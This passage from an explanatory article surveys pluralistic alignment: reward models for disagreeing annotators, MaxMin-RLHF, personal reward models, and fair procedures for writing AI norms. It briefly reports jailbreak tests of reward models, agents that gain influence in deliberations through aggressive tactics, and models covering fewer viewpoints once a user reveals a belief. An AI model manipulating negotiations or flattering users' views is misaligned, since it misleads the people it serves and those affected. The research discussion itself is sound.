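$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores matter more, until only the lowest counts. If three jurors give one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another answer 5, 5 and 5, the first has the higher average, 6.3 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 1.

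Estimating each juror's scores precisely may take a lot of data. Grouping jurors by nationality or another trait reduces the amount needed, but it brings back the risk of stereotyping.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning doesn't require developers to know who the annotators are. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed it to detect hidden context by replacing each answer's score with a range of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the network gives every answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

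$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the means differ by 1, the chance is about 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and about 64% when both are 2. Training adjusts the means and spreads to fit the recorded choices. The spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

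The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's mixed dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They calculated the explained variance, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers' mean scores. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. A second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, showed a similar drop from lower values (0.63 and 0.53, down to 0.41). Explained variance is therefore useful for comparing datasets under one method, but there is no fixed threshold for worrying disagreement.

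The spread can also make a model more cautious. When tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores cut this to 20.3% with the bell-curve version and 13.4% with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

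But this kind of caution can hurt minorities. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant mildly annoys most users, so a rule based only on the lowest scores would leave it out no matter how much other users need it. A wide spread of scores is a good reason to investigate an answer before deciding whether to reject it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, change the goal of training instead. They learn a separate reward function for each group and train the policy to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible:

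$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, r_u is the reward function of group u, and the last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

Developers choose how many groups to look for but do not have to define them in advance. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that reward.

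The paper also proves an impossibility result about ordinary RLHF. Under some technical assumptions, a group gets less from a policy trained on pooled feedback than from one trained for that group alone. The shortfall is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small, unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. MaxMin-RLHF can't eliminate it, because it also produces a single policy. If Ana and Ben want opposite answers equally strongly, the best it can do is give each of them their preferred answer half the time.

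The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and two groups of annotators that GPT-4 simulated. The table gives the results for one pair of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
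|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. MaxMin-RLHF beat it by 15 points with the minority and did no worse with the majority. But its reward models learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the 1:1 row is a fairer comparison, and there the advantage is 8 points. For the other two pairs of groups, that advantage was only about 2 to 3 points, or one or two answers on a test of 50 prompts. Much of the benefit came from balancing the data, which developers can do without a new algorithm.

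Serving the worst-off group can also give a small group with extreme preferences a veto. Suppose 99% of people rate answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.2, while the other 1% dislike both, rating A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. The lowest rating is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so B wins, even though each person in the majority loses 0.7 and each person in the minority gains only 0.2. Sorensen and colleagues note that averaging is also open to influence from fanatics.

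Even identifying the worst-off group is difficult. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 5 to all of them would not change the predicted choices, but it could move the group from last place to first. Developers have to put the groups on a common scale, and their choice of scale partly determines which group gets protection.

### Ensembles without group labels

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward function with an ensemble that reproduces the annotators' split on every pair of answers. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, 70% of the reward functions should too. Developers can train a separate policy on each function. The method needs neither group labels nor annotators' identities. The paper proves that a small ensemble can represent a diverse population accurately.

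*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few rankings can't always represent a population exactly. Its pairwise condition requires, for instance, that if half the people rank A above B, at least half of the representative rankings do too. Some populations make this impossible, for any number of representatives from two to two fewer than the number of people. The condition can always be met when preferences are single-peaked, which means the options lie on a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Political positions from left to right sometimes fit this pattern, but chatbot answers usually vary in several ways at once.

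Anonymous data cause a deeper problem, because different populations can produce identical splits. Suppose that in one population half the people rank A first, B second and C last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another population, half rank B first, A second and C last, and the rest do the reverse. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. An ensemble built for the second population would be perfectly calibrated for the first, but its policies would favour B and C even though half of the first population wants A.

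Asking each person for a second comparison distinguishes these two cases. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. This is the intuition behind the results that Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe for two comparisons per person.

### Personal reward models

A personal reward model goes further and learns the scores of one user. Ana will never make enough comparisons to train a network from scratch, so the usual solution is to borrow from other people. One common design learns a few shared reward functions from everybody's data and estimates only Ana's weights on them:

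$$r_{\text{Ana}}(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

If one shared function rewards detail and another rewards brevity, a few of her choices between long and short answers are enough to estimate roughly how much weight she gives each. Other designs infer a list of numbers that summarises her tastes and feed it to a shared network. Raj's corrections for rating habits also used other people's data, by pulling each person's estimate towards the average. Without that step, the corrections cut the prediction error by 7.0% instead of 8.6%.

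Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, use written descriptions instead of weights. Their model reads a user's past choices, describes what this person probably wants in the current situation, writes weighted criteria and scores the answers against them. It also places the user near one of 50 typical profiles, then averages scores based on the user's own history with scores based on the histories of similar users. The researchers tested it on conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, after other researchers had selected the data for its potential for personalisation. These are the accuracies with an 8-billion-parameter model:

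| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL (infers a summary of each user) | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL (combines shared profiles) | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 scores from the user's history and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, using only 8 scores from similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |

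The two older personal models did worse than the pooled model, which ignores the user's identity. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 2 to 9 points, but personalisation may explain only part of that gain, because P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before it scores and the pooled model doesn't. The last row shows that similar users' histories are a poor substitute for the person's own.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions from individual users. Each question came with one answer written to meet the user's personal criteria and another written to avoid them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. VPL beat the pooled model by 6 to 10 points in two of the three areas, though it had done worse than the pooled model in the *P-GenRM* tests.

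Neither result establishes how much knowing the user helps. Gemini 3 Flash reached its score without users' histories, which Ma and colleagues withheld by default. The unsuitable answers were also slightly worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with at least 4.9 for the suitable ones. Accuracy fell when the researchers added raw histories to the prompt. Turning the histories into explicit criteria before adding them recovered the loss and often produced a gain.

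*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that language models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A personal reward model that predicts Ana's approval more accurately could strengthen this tendency, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. Developers could also reward coverage of opposing views, but that would override some of Ana's preferences.

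Personal rewards also cannot settle conflicts between users. If Ana wants help writing a post that mocks Ben's religion and Ben wants the model to refuse, the developer still has to decide whether the model writes it, however well the reward models predict both preferences.

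## Fair ways to choose one behaviour for everyone

If a model helps Ana to mock Ben's religion, her post may reach people who never used the model. The developer therefore needs one rule for everybody, as with anything a model refuses to all users. Democracies generally fail to satisfy groups with conflicting views, but Casper and colleagues point out that democracies still tend to be more acceptable than less democratic systems. This suggests judging a model's rules partly by how people choose them. Ben may lose the argument over the post and still accept the outcome if he thinks the procedure was fair.

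### Gabriel's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) made an early case for this approach. He first argues that preferences are not a sufficient guide, because people sometimes want things that harm them or want to control how others live, and those who have had few opportunities often learn to want little. A model therefore needs moral principles, and someone has to choose them.

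Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to find the correct moral theory and build it in. This makes alignment a problem that is "political not metaphysical". Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is entirely correct, since the main Western ones all have implausible implications in some cases or leave too much undecided. Even a correct theory would not end the disagreement. Following John Rawls, Gabriel argues that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, which evidence and argument alone are unlikely to resolve. Developers who built in one moral doctrine would therefore be imposing it on everyone who reasonably rejects it. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

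An overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce harm. Rights against violence have wide support but give a model little guidance about what to do, and rights that give more guidance, such as a right to health care, have less support. Published codes of AI ethics might also reveal a consensus. A 2019 review of 84 documents, which Gabriel cites, found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles required, companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented.

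The veil of ignorance is Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or moral beliefs, so nobody can favour their own side. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

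Social choice combines people's actual views. Gabriel sees formidable obstacles, including Arrow's theorem, to a system that continuously combines everyone's preferences. He is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on principles, because their active endorsement gives the result legitimacy. However, somebody has to decide who votes and under which rule, and that decision can reopen the same disputes.

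Ana and Ben could both accept a rule against threats, but that rule would not cover mockery. Behind the veil, a person who might turn out to be either a satirist or a believer could reasonably choose either policy. Their case therefore depends heavily on the third route, voting, which would at least produce an answer.

### Negotiated norms instead of preferences

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that the common goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when a model's actions affect several parties. They also argue that it fails to justify those actions to the people affected, who may disagree about what is valuable. They propose aligning models with whatever principles a fair process produces.

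Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar position by asking what preferences measure. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The developer learns what users would enjoy, but not what the model should do, because a fair arrangement might give copyright holders a veto. On this view, preferences are useful evidence about people's values, but they are not the target of alignment.

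Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the norms those systems follow, with different norms for different roles. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. They consider this more realistic than maximising everyone's preferences, because developers have no incentive to build a perfectly impartial system. People can also debate general norms more easily than the details of training.

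People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could then use norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that people who disagree can use separate systems when those systems barely affect anyone else. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are serious, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

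Separate systems would not help Ben, because the post affects him whichever model writes it. Hypothetical agreement could cover his case, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximating it when time or computing power is limited. But Ben could not correct a wrong prediction about what he would accept. Several research teams have therefore tried asking people directly.

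### Writing a statement that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a language model to draft consensus statements. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, divided them into 746 groups and asked each group questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Participants didn't talk to one another. Each wrote a short opinion, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model used the group's opinions to write 16 candidate statements.

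A reward model then predicted from each person's written opinion how strongly they would agree with each candidate. This is r(x, y, u) in practice, with the written opinion identifying the user. The system combined the predictions using the same family of formulas that Sorensen and colleagues suggest for juries, in which α controls how much inequality matters. It then showed the group the candidate with the highest combined score.

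Participants preferred these statements to those from language models that had only received instructions more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what people had written. But changing α did not reliably affect the average or lowest agreement in a group. One possible reason is that 16 candidates from the same model rarely offered a real choice between pleasing most people and protecting the least satisfied.

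A statement can also win approval by leaving things out. In one of the paper's examples, one participant wanted lower speed limits, another wanted some limits reduced in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The consensus statement was that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education. It left out that two of the three participants wanted at least some limits lowered.

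The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets people object to such omissions. It uses participants' opinions and criticisms to write group statements. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule called maximum equal approval for controversial political questions. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. Suppose 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, while 60% of each side approve of a second. The first has the higher average if the sides are equally large, but Stray's rule picks the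 second. Approval rates also put the sides on a common scale, which MaxMin-RLHF lacks. Somebody still has to decide which groups count as sides. The rule also covers how a model describes a dispute, so it cannot determine whether the model should write Ana's post.

### Representing several positions

Generative social choice can represent a group with several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their opinions on abortion policy and used a language model to produce five statements representing them. The model predicted how much each person would like a new statement and wrote statements intended to appeal to a chosen subset of people.

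The method assigns each participant to one statement, so each of the five statements represents 20 people. It guarantees a form of proportional representation. No 20 people would all rate their assigned statements below some level and all rate the same alternative statement at or above it. This holds for any alternative that anyone could write, including those nobody has proposed.

The original guarantee assumes that the language model predicts ratings accurately and writes the best possible statements. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) proves a weaker version for imperfect models. If predicted ratings are wrong by at most β and the statements fall short of the best possible ones by at most δ, the guarantee loosens by 2β + δ. A group may also have to be larger to be entitled to a statement.

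This protects minorities better than a consensus statement does, because a group with a fifth of the participants can secure a position of its own. Five statements about abortion give the people who decide a more accurate account of the disagreement, but they don't determine which requests a model should refuse.

### Sending an AI agent to the discussion

All these methods need people's input on every new question. Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could represent people instead. They recruited 746 Americans through an online survey platform, with quotas to match the US population. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for using personal data and limits on government surveillance.

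In one process, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf with other agents. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly. In the third, the baseline, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. The table shows how far participants rated the first two above the baseline, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agent | Direct discussion | Share of the gap that agents closed |
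|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

Anthis and colleagues highlight the figures of 82% and 68%. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two measures, so the agents' advantage over the baseline depends on how researchers ask about satisfaction. Even the direct discussion involved only one person, alongside four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to using agents.

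Agents also create new ways to gain influence. In 5,947 deliberations with simulated people, agents moved the final budget closer to their own person's wishes when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or use specific numbers. They also did so when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. A person with a better model or more aggressive instructions could therefore have more influence on the result than other people. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

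In an earlier test, agents drafted policies in ordinary prose for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because giving more to one priority means giving less to another. This fits what Gabriel found in the ethics codes: people, and agents acting for them, can agree on general wording without agreeing on what to do.

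### Who writes the rulebook

Developers face this problem when they write down a model's principles. OpenAI publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Each company decides its own text, though both have experimented with public input.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for its public models. Also in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules, and OpenAI later formed its own team to build on their work. Both companies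 remained free to ignore what the public said. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems could be one way to support fair agreements, but neither project created such a body.

Even if public approval of the rules were binding, they would still be open to interpretation. Suppose voters approve one principle that protects free expression and another that requires respect for religious belief. The two conflict in Ana's request, and the vote does not establish which takes priority. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still use discretion when principles conflict, so a written rulebook moves the aggregation problem from behaviours to principles but does not remove it.

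*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) reports that the principles either conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the preference data it discusses. Many of the judgments made in these cases appear only in the answers a model gives once people are using it, and an audit based on other texts can miss them. The public would therefore need a way to review a model's behaviour as well as its rulebook.

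### Values that no vote can override

A fair process can still produce a bad rule. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. They object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach because a negotiation among people who hold harmful values could endorse those values.

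One proposal is a fixed floor that requires a model to aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The model may not breach these limits to get better results, so it can draft a persuasive sales pitch but cannot invent a customer's testimonial. Above the floor, models should adapt to local conventions and to legitimate disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

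Critics could say that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but argue that each part can be tested without relying on what people prefer: accuracy against facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules are applied predictably.

These tests are useful, but they don't exclude every value Kazeev and Phan want to rule out. A person can have every fact right and still favour caste segregation. Lawfulness could support the persecution of gay people in countries where the law requires it. Kazeev and Phan reply that they mean predictable and impersonal rules rather than obedience to every statute, but officials can also apply a cruel law predictably. Ruling out such values requires a further commitment, such as equal rights, which people would have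 to choose and justify in the way Gabriel describes.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But benchmarks and audits can only measure whether a model meets a standard. If a community challenges the standard itself, someone has to rule on the challenge, and a developer would be judging its own rules if it did so.
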